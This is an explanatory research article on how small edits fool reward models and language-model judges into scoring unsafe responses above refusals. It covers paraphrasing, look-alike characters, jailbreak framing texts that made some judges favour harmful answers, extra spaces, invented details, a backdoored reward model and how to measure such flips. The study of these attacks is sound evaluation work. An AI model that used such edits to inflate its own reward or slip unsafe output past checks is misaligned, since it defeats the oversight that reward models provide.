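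This test covered chat and safety prompts together. To get separate safety results, Wu and colleagues trained their own reward model in the standard way. Paraphrasing reduced its ranking accuracy most on safety prompts, by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 5.0 points on ordinary chat and 4.9 on reasoning tasks. This may be because its training data had no examples specifically about safety, so the result may not apply to reward models trained to recognize refusals.

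Paraphrases made by a language model can change the meaning slightly, though Wu and colleagues checked a small number by hand and found them reasonable. They also tested replacing letters with characters from other alphabets that look the same, such as the Latin "e" with the Cyrillic "е". A human reader can't see the change, but the model receives different tokens. The Skywork model's accuracy fell from 90% to 59%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

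People would certainly still rank the two responses in the same order after this edit. But the odd characters appear in the prompt and both responses, so the drop probably occurs because the model processes the text poorly, not because it now favors unsafe answers. Disguising only the unsafe response might well lower its score, since the refusal would remain easy to process.

Random typing errors had a smaller effect on the Skywork model. Changing one letter in 30% of the words reduced its accuracy by about five percentage points. Similarly crude edits chosen by a search flipped nearly all the rankings of Tamber and colleagues' reward model. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ, but it suggests that crude edits work mainly because a search selects them and only the rejected response is edited.

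The alterations in *reWordBench* designed specifically for safety prompts surround the request with one of four jailbreak texts and leave the responses unchanged. These texts tell the chatbot to play a character who never refuses. In one example, the request is for a roofer's passport number, and the reward model chooses between a short apology and a reply that gives a number.

The effects varied widely between models and jailbreak texts. The earlier Skywork model ranked 91% of the safety pairs correctly without the jailbreak texts and between 87% and 95% with them. InternLM2, a 20-billion-parameter model, fell from 87% to 32% with one jailbreak text, which means it scored the harmful answer above the refusal about two times in three. It fell to 47% with another text and hardly changed with the other two. These cases are not flips as defined here, because the edits change the prompt, but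 they show that whether a reward model scores a refusal higher can depend heavily on how the request is framed, even when both answers stay the same.

### Extra spaces

Some edits raise a score without changing any words. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that the larger Skywork-V2 model in the table of flip rates often scores a response higher when extra spaces are added between words. They compared each response with an edited version of itself, so their results measure score inflation directly.

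An automated search found the bias. A language model looks at several responses to the same prompt and their scores, and suggests features that might explain the higher scores. Another language model adds each feature to existing responses with as few other changes as possible. The reward model then scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for a human reader, picks the better one. The search keeps features that raise the reward model's score but lead Claude to pick the version without them, then proposes variations on those features.

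The discovery was partly accidental. The prompts asked for the chatbot's opinion on political events and politicians, and one sampled response contained a typo. The search began with spelling mistakes and then moved on to related features.

| Feature added to the response | Average change in score | How often Claude preferred the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
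| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model correctly penalized misspelled and repeated words but rewarded triple spacing. The difference between 0.91 and 0.41 may not mean much, because both figures come from small batches of prompts used during the search. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spacing on their other topics, the reward model showed the same bias on most of the conversational prompts that called for plain text.

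Extra spaces have a modest effect. A rise of 0.91 in the score multiplies the estimated odds of being preferred by about 2.5, and a rise of 0.41 multiplies them by 1.5. In the invented lock-picking example, where the instructions scored −0.8 and the refusal 1.2, neither rise would lift the instructions above the refusal. Extra spaces could still reverse a close comparison or add to the effect of other edits. They are also easy to insert and would leave every instruction in a harmful response readable.

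A benchmark that edits both responses can miss a bias like this one, because if the edit gives both a similar bonus, their order won't change, however large the bonus is. One alteration in *reWordBench* puts extra spaces around punctuation marks in both responses, and it reduced the reward models' accuracy by at most two percentage points. This edit is not quite the same as triple spacing, and it was tested on different models. Wu and colleagues found that some alterations changed the scores a great deal but had little effect on accuracy.

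Wang and colleagues also found appended sentences that seem to raise the scores of responses to requests for help with unethical behavior. Some describe mistakes that get people caught. In one example, a user asks how to get into a sold-out concert without a ticket, and the original reply is a one-line refusal. The edited reply keeps the refusal but adds that nervous behavior and mismatched identification tend to give people away. This makes the reply less safe because it hints at what to avoid.

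The feature passed a check on a separate set of prompts. In the final test, 10 of the 17 remaining features were statistically significant for both the reward model and Claude, so any single one calls for some caution. Unlike an endorsement, the edit adds information to the response, so a higher score for it would be a mistake about content, not just style.

Invented details had a much larger effect than spaces. For questions about events that never happened, adding specific false details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which multiplies the estimated odds by about 12. Claude preferred the version with the false details only 15.6% of the time. An increase of that size would be enough for a flip in the lock-picking example. The responses were misleading rather than dangerous, and the edits changed their content, but the result indicates how much a few added phrases can raise a leading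 reward model's score.

### Language-model judges

Developers sometimes use a language model as a judge instead of a reward model with a scoring layer. The judge takes the prompt and two responses, labeled A and B, and indicates which response is better. A judge might seem harder to fool because it can use what the language model has learned about following instructions and assessing arguments.

The three judges that Wu and colleagues tested had many of the same weaknesses. A 70-billion-parameter judge from Skywork fell from 92% to 82% accuracy after paraphrasing and to 59% when look-alike characters replaced ordinary letters. On Python code, misleading "good" and "bad" comments reduced its accuracy from 99% to 42% and that of a smaller Skywork judge from 97% to 21%.

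The judges differed most on jailbreak texts. The large Skywork judge still ranked at least 89% of the safety pairs correctly with any of the four texts. Meta's Self-taught Evaluator, a judge of the same size, fell from 91% to 8% with one text and to 12% with another. With those two texts, it almost always chose the harmful answer over the refusal. Perhaps it treated the jailbreak text as instructions rather than as part of the material it had to assess.

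All ten models in *reWordBench* were among the leaders on *RewardBench* in December 2024, so these numbers don't describe the strongest judges in use today.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a simpler failure in judges that decide whether an answer is correct. These judges can mark a response as correct when it contains only a colon or a stock opening line that promises a solution. Such a response is wrong but harmless, so the finding doesn't establish that a colon would help an unsafe response beat a refusal.

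## How score inflation is measured

In the experiments described so far, masked-model swaps succeeded 99.3% of the time, rewording 41.0% and inserted sentences 2.33%. These rates don't show which edit raises scores most, because the studies defined success differently, allowed different numbers of search attempts and chose their test pairs in different ways.

### Different measures of the same edits

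In this invented example, an auditor makes one edit to the unsafe response in each of six pairs and leaves the refusal unchanged. If the edit raises the unsafe response's score, it lowers the margin, which is the refusal's score minus the unsafe response's score.

| Pair | Margin before | Margin after | Change in the unsafe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
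| C | 2.0 | −0.3 | +2.3 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| E | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| F | 5.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 |

The attack success rate is 40%, because two of the five pairs that started in the right order flipped (A and C). Ranking accuracy fell by only 17 percentage points, from five pairs out of six to four. The edit raised the unsafe response's score in 67% of pairs, and the average increase across all six was 0.7 points.

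F counts as a failure in the success rate, just like D, although its unsafe response gained almost as many points as C's. Ranking accuracy reflects only the net change, so the correction of E cancels one of the two flips. The average gain comes almost entirely from C and F. If the auditor had also edited the refusals, a change in margin would not show which response's score had moved.

The share of single edits that raise the score has the advantage of not depending on how long a search runs. Tamber and colleagues report it alongside their search results. But it gives B's 0.1 points the same weight as C's 2.3, and zero is the wrong baseline for some edits. A swap that doesn't affect a response's quality will probably raise its score about half the time, because scores vary a little with wording.

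Even if only a small share of edits raise the score of an unsafe response, a search over many edits can still raise it substantially. Suppose the score changes from single edits are normally distributed, with a mean of −0.1 points and a standard deviation of 0.1. Only about one edit in six would raise the score, but the best of 256 would typically add 0.18 points. If each step of a search gained that much, the search would close a two-point margin in about a dozen steps.

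### Why score gains don't compare across models

A gain of two points can be large for one reward model and trivial for another. Multiplying all of a model's scores by five would not change its rankings or its accuracy on any benchmark, but an edit that used to add two points would now add ten. The Bradley-Terry formula converts score differences into odds, but those odds are the model's own estimates, and some models are far more confident than their accuracy justifies.

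Some scores don't even come from the same kind of calculation. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models of three types. Most had the usual linear layer. Others were language models that compare two responses and answer "A" or "B", and their score for a response is the logarithm of the probability of that answer. The third type consisted of chatbots trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their score is

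r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where π is the trained chatbot, π_ref is the model it started from and β is a constant. Doubling β doubles every difference between scores.

One solution is to report the percentage of the original margin that an edit closes. In the lock-picking example, the margin was 2.0. The two-word edit added 1.7 points and closed 85% of it, while the five-word edit added 2.3 and closed 115%. An edit that closes more than 100% flips the ranking. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the percentage, but the measure becomes erratic when the original margin is small. For example, a gain of 0.1 closes 200% of a margin of 0.05.

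Another solution is to divide gains by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores on ordinary responses. Tamber and colleagues do something similar when they train chatbots against different reward models. They score the untrained chatbot's responses to all the training prompts, then use the mean and standard deviation of those scores to put the rewards on a common scale.

### The effect of the search budget

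A reward model can look robust because the search for edits stopped too early. The one direct test of this used a retriever rather than a reward model. Tamber and colleagues ran a small and a large search for crude edits against two versions of the retriever.

| Retriever | Small search | Large search |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained to resist crude edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

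The small search kept 8 beams, made 8 variants of each and stopped after 128 steps, so it scored at most 8,192 texts. The large search, the one used on reward models, scored at most 131,072. The success rates against the defended retriever correspond to 27 of 291 passages with the small search and 227 with the large one. The training appeared to prevent almost nine in ten successful attacks when measured with the small search, but about one in five when measured with the large search.

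When the large search succeeded against the defended retriever, it took about 193 steps on average, well past the point where the small search stopped. The small search also had fewer beams and variants, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the step limit.

Nobody has published the same comparison for a reward model. The numbers might be quite different, because a passage had to rank first among 8.8 million to count as a success here, whereas an unsafe response only has to beat one refusal. But a failed search of any kind shows only that the method used found nothing within its budget.

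The right search budget depends on the question. Searching as hard as possible makes sense for finding out whether high-scoring unsafe texts exist or whether a defense works. But such a search doesn't represent an outsider who can obtain only 1,000 scores, which would cover fewer than four steps of the large search. A study could address both cases by reporting the success rate at several budgets.

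### What the step averages mean

The average number of steps to a flip seems to show how much editing a response needs. However, Tamber and colleagues record a failed search as 512 steps, so their averages mix the length of successful searches with the number of failures. The two are easy to separate:

average among flips = (overall average − share of failures × 512) / share of flips.

For crude edits, this is (97.9 − 0.067 × 512) / 0.933, or about 68.

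| Source of edits | Reported average | Failures out of 300 | Average among flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | 97.9 | 20 | 68 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 93.8 | 14 | 73 |
| Masked-model swaps | 48.6 | 2 | 45 |

When failures are excluded, crude edits needed slightly fewer steps than gradient-guided swaps, which reverses the reported order. This doesn't show that crude edits are more efficient, because gradient-guided swaps flipped six more responses, and those were probably difficult. If the six took about 300 steps each, they would account for the whole difference.

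The calculation relies on the paper's description of its method. The caption of the results table instead describes the averages as steps for a successful attack, which would mean the reported figures are already the averages among flips. The method description is more likely to be right, because the averages rise steeply where many searches fail.

Counting each failed search as 512 steps affects the average more for models that are harder to flip. Crude edits flipped 86.0% of responses for the 1-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model and 57.3% for the 3-billion-parameter version. The average number of steps was 198 for the smaller model and 347 for the larger one with failures included, but about 147 and 224 among flips alone. Roughly half of the apparent difference in steps therefore comes from the failures. The value 512 is also arbitrary, since a failed search might have succeeded at step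 600 or never. A median would avoid the problem as long as more than half of the searches succeed.

### Whether the edits are small

How much 45 swaps change a response depends on its length. Each step makes one edit, so the number of steps roughly equals the number of edits, although several edits may change the same word. In a 100-word response, 45 masked-model swaps could change almost half of the words. A response would need about 1,100 words for 45 swaps to equal 4.1% of its words, the share that BERT-Attack changes in a review.

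The measured size of crude edits also depends on the unit. A 300-word response has perhaps 1,800 characters. If all 68 edits changed single characters, they would affect less than 4% of the characters but could damage 68 different words, or 23% of the total, which a reader would notice. Studies should therefore report the share of words changed, with both its average and its distribution, since some responses, like the slur-generator guide, need far more edits than others.

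The share of words changed only roughly indicates how much an edit alters a response's meaning, since replacing one word can reverse an instruction and replacing a dozen others can change nothing important.

### Whether the edited response is still unsafe

A flip matters for safety only if the edited response could still do harm. Tamber and colleagues define failure by the ranking alone so that they don't have to decide what counts as harmful. This works well for comparing attacks across different kinds of scoring models, but a claim about unsafe responses requires someone to make that decision.

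A search that maximizes a score can change the text so that it deserves a higher score. In one of the paper's examples, a reranker scores a passage about trees against a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic. After 128 masked-model swaps, the second half of the passage is about coffee and describes its drinkers falling into comas, and the passage ranks first. It is nonsense, but no longer completely off-topic. A search on an unsafe response may similarly add warnings or weaken the instructions, as it did with the slur generator.

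Edits intended to preserve meaning can also change whether a response is correct. Zang and colleagues illustrate synonym replacement with a response that calls flæskesteg, a Danish pork dish, a "roast beef dish", and the reworded version no longer contains the mistake. In their example of a lengthened response, the original correctly works out that a date falls on a Tuesday, but the longer version says Wednesday. A reward model would be right to change its scores after these edits.

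Few of the studies checked whether harmful responses were still harmful after editing. Wu and colleagues read a small number of their paraphrases. Wang and colleagues used Claude to make comparisons that test whether the higher score was deserved, but not whether the response was still harmful. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports no check of either kind.

A sound check would use graders who don't know which texts have been edited. They would rate the original and edited responses separately, on a fixed scale, for how much practical help each gives someone who wants to do harm. A flip would count only if the edit had not lowered this rating much. Graders would also say whether they prefer the refusal to the edited response. Both measures are necessary, because people would also prefer the refusal to text that is too garbled to be dangerous.

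Graders can correct a success rate by checking only a sample of the flips. Suppose they check 100 randomly chosen flips from the crude-edit attack and find that 80 are still harmful and worse than the refusal. The success rate would then fall from 93.3% to about 75%, plus or minus about seven percentage points.

A language model could do most of the grading, but the edits might fool it too. Misleading labels and jailbreak texts changed the verdicts of several language-model judges, so a grader that is accurate on ordinary text may not be accurate on edited text. Its ratings of edited responses should be compared with human ratings. A capable grader may also overstate how dangerous an edited response still is, by understanding scrambled instructions that most people could not follow or by filling in missing steps from its own knowledge.

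### Which pairs enter the test

Leaving out the pairs that a reward model ranked wrongly at first is reasonable, but the flip rate is then a share of the correctly ranked pairs, not of all pairs. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, the larger Skywork-V2 model agreed with 61.9% of the harmlessness labels, or about 1,431 of 2,312 pairs. Rewording flipped 586 of these pairs, or 41.0%, which is 25.3% of all pairs. In the other 881 pairs, the model disagreed with the label before any edits.

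On TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, appended phrases flipped 85.0% of the same model's correct rankings. But the model had ranked only 28.4% of the pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, so the 85.0% is a share of about 306 pairs out of 1,077. The model may be very bad at these questions, but more likely many of the labels reflect something other than truth. The labels for rejected answers came from an automatic comparison with a reference answer, which can penalize a correct answer for being short.

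Because the labels are noisy, some flips are also corrections. Suppose the harmlessness labels and the Skywork model are each right 74.4% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They would then agree on 61.9% of pairs, as observed. Both would be wrong on about 11% of the pairs where they agree, and a flip there would rank the better response higher. The true share could be higher or lower, because nobody knows how accurate the labels are and the mistakes are probably not independent. Having several people relabel the pairs that flipped would show how many of those flips were corrections.

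Tamber and colleagues' stricter filter keeps only prompts that every tested model gets right, so the comparison is fair because all the models are tested on the same prompts. But these prompts tend to be easy and probably have wide margins, so success rates on typical prompts could be higher. The filter also excludes mistakes that models make without an attack. The undefended model scored 65.3% on *RewardBench 2* before any edits, and a developer filtering out bad responses has to worry about those errors as well as the ones an attacker can cause.

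### Reward Auditor

Accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero. If an edit reduced every margin from 2.0 to 1.0, accuracy would not change, but the model's estimated probability that people prefer the chosen response would fall from 88% to 73%. Zang and colleagues call this probability the model's confidence, and *Reward Auditor* tests whether a type of edit lowers it systematically.

1. Calculate the confidence for every pair before and after the edit, and subtract the second from the first. A positive difference is a loss of confidence.
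2. Divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. This is the effect size.
3. Reverse the sign of each difference at random and recalculate the test statistic, which is the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how often the random versions give a result at least as large as the real one. If this happens c times in B repetitions, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1).

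If the edit had no systematic effect, gains and losses of confidence would be equally likely, and the real result would look like the random ones. If four of 999 repetitions match or exceed the real result, the p-value is 0.005. Zang and colleagues prefer this test to a standard t-test because the differences often didn't follow a normal distribution. A model fails if the loss is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a limit that the user sets.

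The method tests each of the 26 reward models with ten types of text edits. Five change the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or a random username. The other five change both responses by substituting synonyms, lengthening the text, adding formatting or translating it. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so the method includes a correction for multiple tests.

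Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 models failed on chat prompts. However, the significance marks in their results show at least one significant loss for 22 models, and significant losses under both prompt edits and response edits for 15.

On prompts that a chatbot should refuse, which are more relevant here, 19 models had at least one significant loss of confidence by the same criteria. Synonyms caused a significant loss in 17 models, while extra spaces around punctuation did so in five. For the larger Skywork-V2 model, only synonyms had a significant effect, and the effect size was 0.20, which is usually considered small. These edits applied to both responses and were not selected by a search to favor the unsafe one. The results show that rewording often lowers reward models' confidence in a refusal, but they don't show that it raises the harmful answer's score.

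The test counts only losses of confidence, so a model that is very sensitive to style can still pass. When Zang and colleagues lengthened the responses to these prompts, one model, ArmoRM, became much more confident in the refusals (effect size −1.72), which counts as a pass. But if longer responses raise the model's confidence that much, shorter ones might lower it.

Effect size can also be a misleading measure of severity. Suppose an edit lowers one model's confidence by about 0.01 on every pair, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The effect size is 2, although hardly any rankings change. In a second model, the edit lowers confidence by 0.8 on one pair in twenty and has no effect on the rest. The ranking of every affected pair flips, but the effect size is only 0.23. The second model is more dangerous because an attacker can look for the pairs on which the edit works.

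Zang and colleagues argue that their measure predicts what happens in training. They chose five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, and used each to train two chatbots, one normally and one with edited prompts and styles. GPT-5 compared the two chatbots' answers. The chatbot trained with edits tended to win less often when the reward model's risk score was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Changes in accuracy had a weaker correlation with the win rate, at −0.261. The comparison favors their measure, since they picked models that were far apart on risk but not on accuracy. The training prompts were also ordinary chat, so the experiment provides little evidence about unsafe responses.

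### What a test of unsafe responses should report

A test designed to measure score inflation would pair responses that graders have confirmed are harmful with refusals that people clearly prefer, and edit only the harmful responses. The results would include the number of pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly before any edits and the distribution of the initial margins between the two scores, because an edit that reverses a margin of 0.1 is much less surprising than one that reverses a margin of 5.

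The most useful result for the edits is a curve of the share of responses flipped against the number of texts scored. The share of words changed would show how large the edits were, and the share of the margin closed would show how close the failed attempts came to a flip. The test also needs a control that applies the same number of random edits without a search, to separate the effect of the search from ordinary variation in scores.

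Safety results should be reported with their own sample size, counted in prompts. Three rejected responses to the same prompt are all compared with the same refusal, so they aren't three independent tests. If about 29 of Tamber and colleagues' 100 prompts concern safety, as estimated earlier, a 90% success rate on those prompts would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

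Results should include the graders' verdicts alongside the raw success rate. Suppose a study tests 400 harmful responses. The search flips 310 within 512 steps and 90 within the first 1,000 texts scored, while random edits flip 12. Graders judge 240 of the 310 to be still usable and still worse than the refusal. The raw success rate would be 78%, but the rate for responses that remain unsafe would be 60%.

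## Why small edits change the score

A search that keeps only the highest-scoring edits can raise almost any score that varies with wording. This explains why the edits it finds raise the unsafe response's score, but not why wording affects the score so much. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training data, in the network's internal state and in the value it gives to single words. The evidence is uneven, and little of it comes from editing unsafe responses.

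### Cues that usually accompany safety

In most safety training pairs, the refusal differs from the unsafe answer in several ways at once. For example, it contains no harmful instructions, and it also sounds cautious. Suppose a reward model tracks only these two properties:

score = 0.2 − a · harm + b · caution.

The refusal has harm 0 and caution 1, and the lock-picking instructions have harm 1 and caution 0. If a and b are both 1, the scores are 1.2 and −0.8, as in the earlier example. The training loss depends only on the margin between the scores, which is a + b. A model with a = 2 and b = 0, whose scores don't depend on tone, therefore fits this pair as well as a model with a = 0 and b = 2, whose scores don't depend on harm. To distinguish the two models, the training data would need pairs in which the more harmful response is not also the less cautious one, such as a refusal paired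 with a dangerous answer in an equally cautious tone.

With a and b both equal to 1, making the instructions sound as cautious as the refusal adds one point and closes half the margin. To flip the ranking, an edit has to raise caution above 2, twice the refusal's level. Ordinary responses might never reach that level, but the formula doesn't cap caution, and a search can include text that nobody would write. This may be one reason why flips often take dozens of swaps and produce odd text.

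In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues similarly argued that image classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right label in the training data but stop predicting it when the input changes slightly. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* applies this idea to reward models and looks for such features inside the network.

### Sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a reward model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. In the larger Skywork-V2 model, each list has 4,096 numbers. A single number often helps represent many unrelated things, which makes the list hard to interpret.

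A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts this list into a much longer one in which most entries are zero, then tries to rebuild the original list from it. Training minimizes

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z),

where h is the original list, ĥ is the rebuilt one and z is the long list, whose entries are never negative. The first term penalizes inaccurate copies, and the second penalizes using many entries. Since the autoencoder can use only a few entries at a time, each one tends to represent something recognizable, such as an apology or a piece of computer code. Researchers call these entries features. The autoencoders in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* have 16,384 of them.

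### Detecting flipped pairs

The paper tests whether a small classifier can tell unedited pairs of responses from pairs whose ranking was flipped by an edit. The method averages each feature over all the tokens in each response, then gives the classifier the absolute differences between the two responses' averages. The classifier trains on 70% of the pairs and is tested on the rest. The paper repeats this with a second classifier that uses the raw activations instead of the features. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

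| Reward model | Rewording, raw activations | Rewording, autoencoder features | Phrases, raw activations | Phrases, autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion parameters (Llama) | 50.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Skywork-V2, 4 billion parameters (Qwen) | 56.1% | 94.9% | 77.5% | 94.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 54.1% | 92.1% | 78.8% | 95.5% |
| Backdoored model | 51.4% | 92.7% | 73.6% | 98.2% |

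Flipped pairs are clearly distinguishable in the autoencoder features. The raw activations must contain the same information, because the autoencoder computes its features from them, but averaging over tokens probably hides it. If a cue appears at only one token in 200, the other 199 can obscure it in the raw average, but it still stands out in a feature that is zero everywhere else.

However, the trace may come from the editing and be unrelated to the flip. The test compares flipped pairs with untouched originals and leaves out pairs that were reworded but kept their order, so a classifier that only recognized GPT-4o's writing style would also do well. Adding the omitted pairs would show whether the trace predicts a flip or only a rewrite.

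A further test partly addresses this problem. When Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, the accuracy of the classifier for the larger Skywork model fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. With a new set of appended phrases, it fell from 93.9% to 83.1%. The classifier therefore relied partly, but not entirely, on features specific to GPT-4o's rewording and the original phrases. Its ability to rank pairs held up better. Given one flipped pair and one original, it rated the flipped pair as more suspicious 89.6% of the time for Claude's rewrites and 97.5% of the time for the new phrases. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a badly placed cut-off. But Claude is also a chatbot, so the classifier may be detecting a trace that many chatbots leave when they reword text.

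### Whether these features cause the flips

The paper calls a feature unstable if the average difference between the two responses on that feature changes a lot after editing. This definition doesn't depend on the score, so a feature could respond strongly to GPT-4o's style and count as unstable without affecting the ranking.

Suppressing features is a better test of whether they cause a flip. If certain features do, suppressing them should restore the correct order more often than suppressing others. The paper tests this on the backdoored model by suppressing the 200 features that increase most after editing and, separately, 200 features chosen at random.

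| What flipped the ranking | Order restored, selected features | Order restored, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Appended phrases | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| The backdoor's secret word | 95.1% | 14.1% |

The backdoor result shows that the method can find a cause when a few features are responsible. For appended phrases, the selected features do noticeably better than random ones, so they probably cause some of the flips. For rewording, the rates for selected and random features differ by about one pair out of 158, so there is no sign that the selected features matter. Many small shifts across the network could be responsible instead. This would fit the paper's finding that the influence of rewording is spread over many words, whereas that of an appended phrase is concentrated in the phrase itself.

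Suppressing random features repairs a third of the reworded pairs. This may be because the rewording search stops as soon as the order flips, which probably leaves many margins so close to zero that any disturbance can reverse the order again. The method also adds a disturbance of its own by replacing the network's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. On unedited pairs, the same random suppression broke about 13% of the correct rankings.

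### Features behind safety judgments

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, used sparse autoencoders to study how reward models recognize safe responses. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs from safety datasets, then measured how much more active each feature was in chosen responses than in rejected ones:

s = (chosen activity − rejected activity) / (chosen activity + rejected activity + C).

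The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative values, and 32 of them got the top rating.

The highest-ranked feature has an s of 0.59, which means it is at least 3.8 times as active in chosen responses as in rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as a feature for harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, which should be more common in rejected responses. Refusals may activate it by naming the harm they decline to help with, as the refusal to write a slur generator does. If naming a harm raises the score, adding a warning to an unsafe response could raise its score too. The masked-model search did add talk of outrage and harm to the slur-generator guide. This explanation is only a guess, because *SAFER* does not test edits to responses.

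To check whether the 32 features matter, Shi and colleagues ranked the training pairs by how strongly these features favored the chosen response, swapped the labels on the top 5%, and trained new reward models. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety prompts fell from 94.86% to 75.14%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat rose slightly, from 89.11% to 90.50%. Swapping a random 5% of labels left safety accuracy at 93.92%. Swapping only 0.5% of the labels, on about 510 pairs selected using the features, reduced it to 86.89%.

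Swapping the labels on a fairly small group of training pairs can therefore change a reward model's safety judgments a great deal without harming its judgment of chat. Removing these pairs would probably do less damage, because swapping their labels trains the model to prefer the worse response. If safety judgments depend on so few examples, those examples may include few responses that have a cautious tone but harmful content, or harmless content without a cautious tone.

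### The value of single words

A reward model may also give higher or lower scores to certain words regardless of what a response uses them to say. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

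The highest scores mostly went to sensible answers like "love" and "freedom". The lowest-scoring answers varied more. One model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while another from the same developer gave them to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some terms for minority groups, and in one model "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of all. Christian and colleagues suggest that such terms appear disproportionately often in rejected responses. If so, the terms would help predict the label in training without indicating whether a response is harmful.

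Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After accounting for whether a word is positive or negative, this held for five of the ten models on the original question and for eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The reward models started as language models that learned to predict likely text, which may explain the bias. The bias might also help explain why masked-model swaps need fewer steps than other swaps, since a masked language model tends to propose common words, but nobody has tested this connection.

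Formatting can matter as much as word choice. In one 2-billion-parameter reward model, "LOVE" scored about 4.6 on its own. A gradient-guided search found that the same word between pairs of asterisks, which mark bold text, scored 9.0. That increase raises the model's estimated odds of the answer being preferred more than 80-fold.

The search also found broken English that scored high. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", an answer containing "Keep it imperfections beautiful" scored 9.7, while jumbles of code scored below −16. Reward models may therefore penalize some kinds of nonsense much more than others, so a search would still have plenty of garbled text to use.

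The ten models also differed from one another. Christian and colleagues had them rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average between two models was 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs of items in the same order. Swapping in a word that one model scores highly may therefore do little to another model's score.

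One-word answers are very different from the responses that reward models usually score, and none of these questions involved a dangerous request. In a long response, the effect of a word depends on the text around it. The study shows that reward models rank words in odd ways, but not how much those rankings contribute to flips.

### Widely dispersed hidden states

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, propose a cause in the geometry of the final layer. The score is the product of two lists of numbers, the final layer's weights w and the network's last hidden state h:

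r = w · h = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ.

Here ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two lists, calculated in the same way as the length of a gradient, and θ is the angle between them. A response can get an extreme score because its hidden state points in a favorable direction or because its hidden state is long. The Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it by widening margins that are already large, for example by making hidden states longer.

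Hong and colleagues say that over-optimization comes mainly from the excessive spread of these lengths. They define over-optimization as accuracy rising on the training data and similar examples while falling on new prompts or on responses from unfamiliar language models. Their definition doesn't cover responses that someone has edited to raise the score, but the explanation could extend to flips because edited text is also unfamiliar.

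Changing only the length of the hidden state can't flip this pair, because it scales the score without changing its sign. Doubling the length would move the lock-picking instructions from −0.8 to −1.6, further below the refusal. Shortening it could at best bring the score close to zero, still short of the refusal's 1.2. To flip the pair, an edit has to change the direction of the hidden state. Length still affects the size of the gain, because the same change in cos θ adds twice as many points when the hidden state is twice as long. Length alone could flip a pair only if both scores had the same sign. For example, a longer hidden state could raise an unsafe response from 1.0 to 1.3, past a refusal at 1.2.

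### Model size and accuracy

If small size were the only reason reward models are easy to fool, larger ones should resist edits better. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork-V2 models built on Llama chatbots of different sizes. All three were trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as is known, none was trained to resist edits.

| Parameters | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Average steps among masked-model flips |
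|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 90 |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 142 |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 91 |

The last column uses the formula from the previous section to exclude failed searches. The middle-sized model was the hardest to flip with all three kinds of edits, while the smallest and largest were about equally easy. With masked-model swaps, they differed by only four responses out of 300. The success rate for sentence insertion, which doesn't measure flips, rose with model size, from 0.46% to 0.56% to 2.01%.

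Because there was only one model of each size, the 3-billion-parameter model's advantage could be an accident of its training. But the results don't support the idea that size alone makes a reward model robust.

Training data may matter more. Tamber and colleagues' own undefended reward model started from the same 3-billion-parameter chatbot as the middle Skywork model but was trained on far fewer pairs. Crude edits flipped 93.3% of its rankings, compared with 57.3% for the Skywork model. The two models differ in other ways too. More data doesn't reliably protect a model either, since the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was trained on 26 million pairs and was still nearly as easy to flip as the undefended model.

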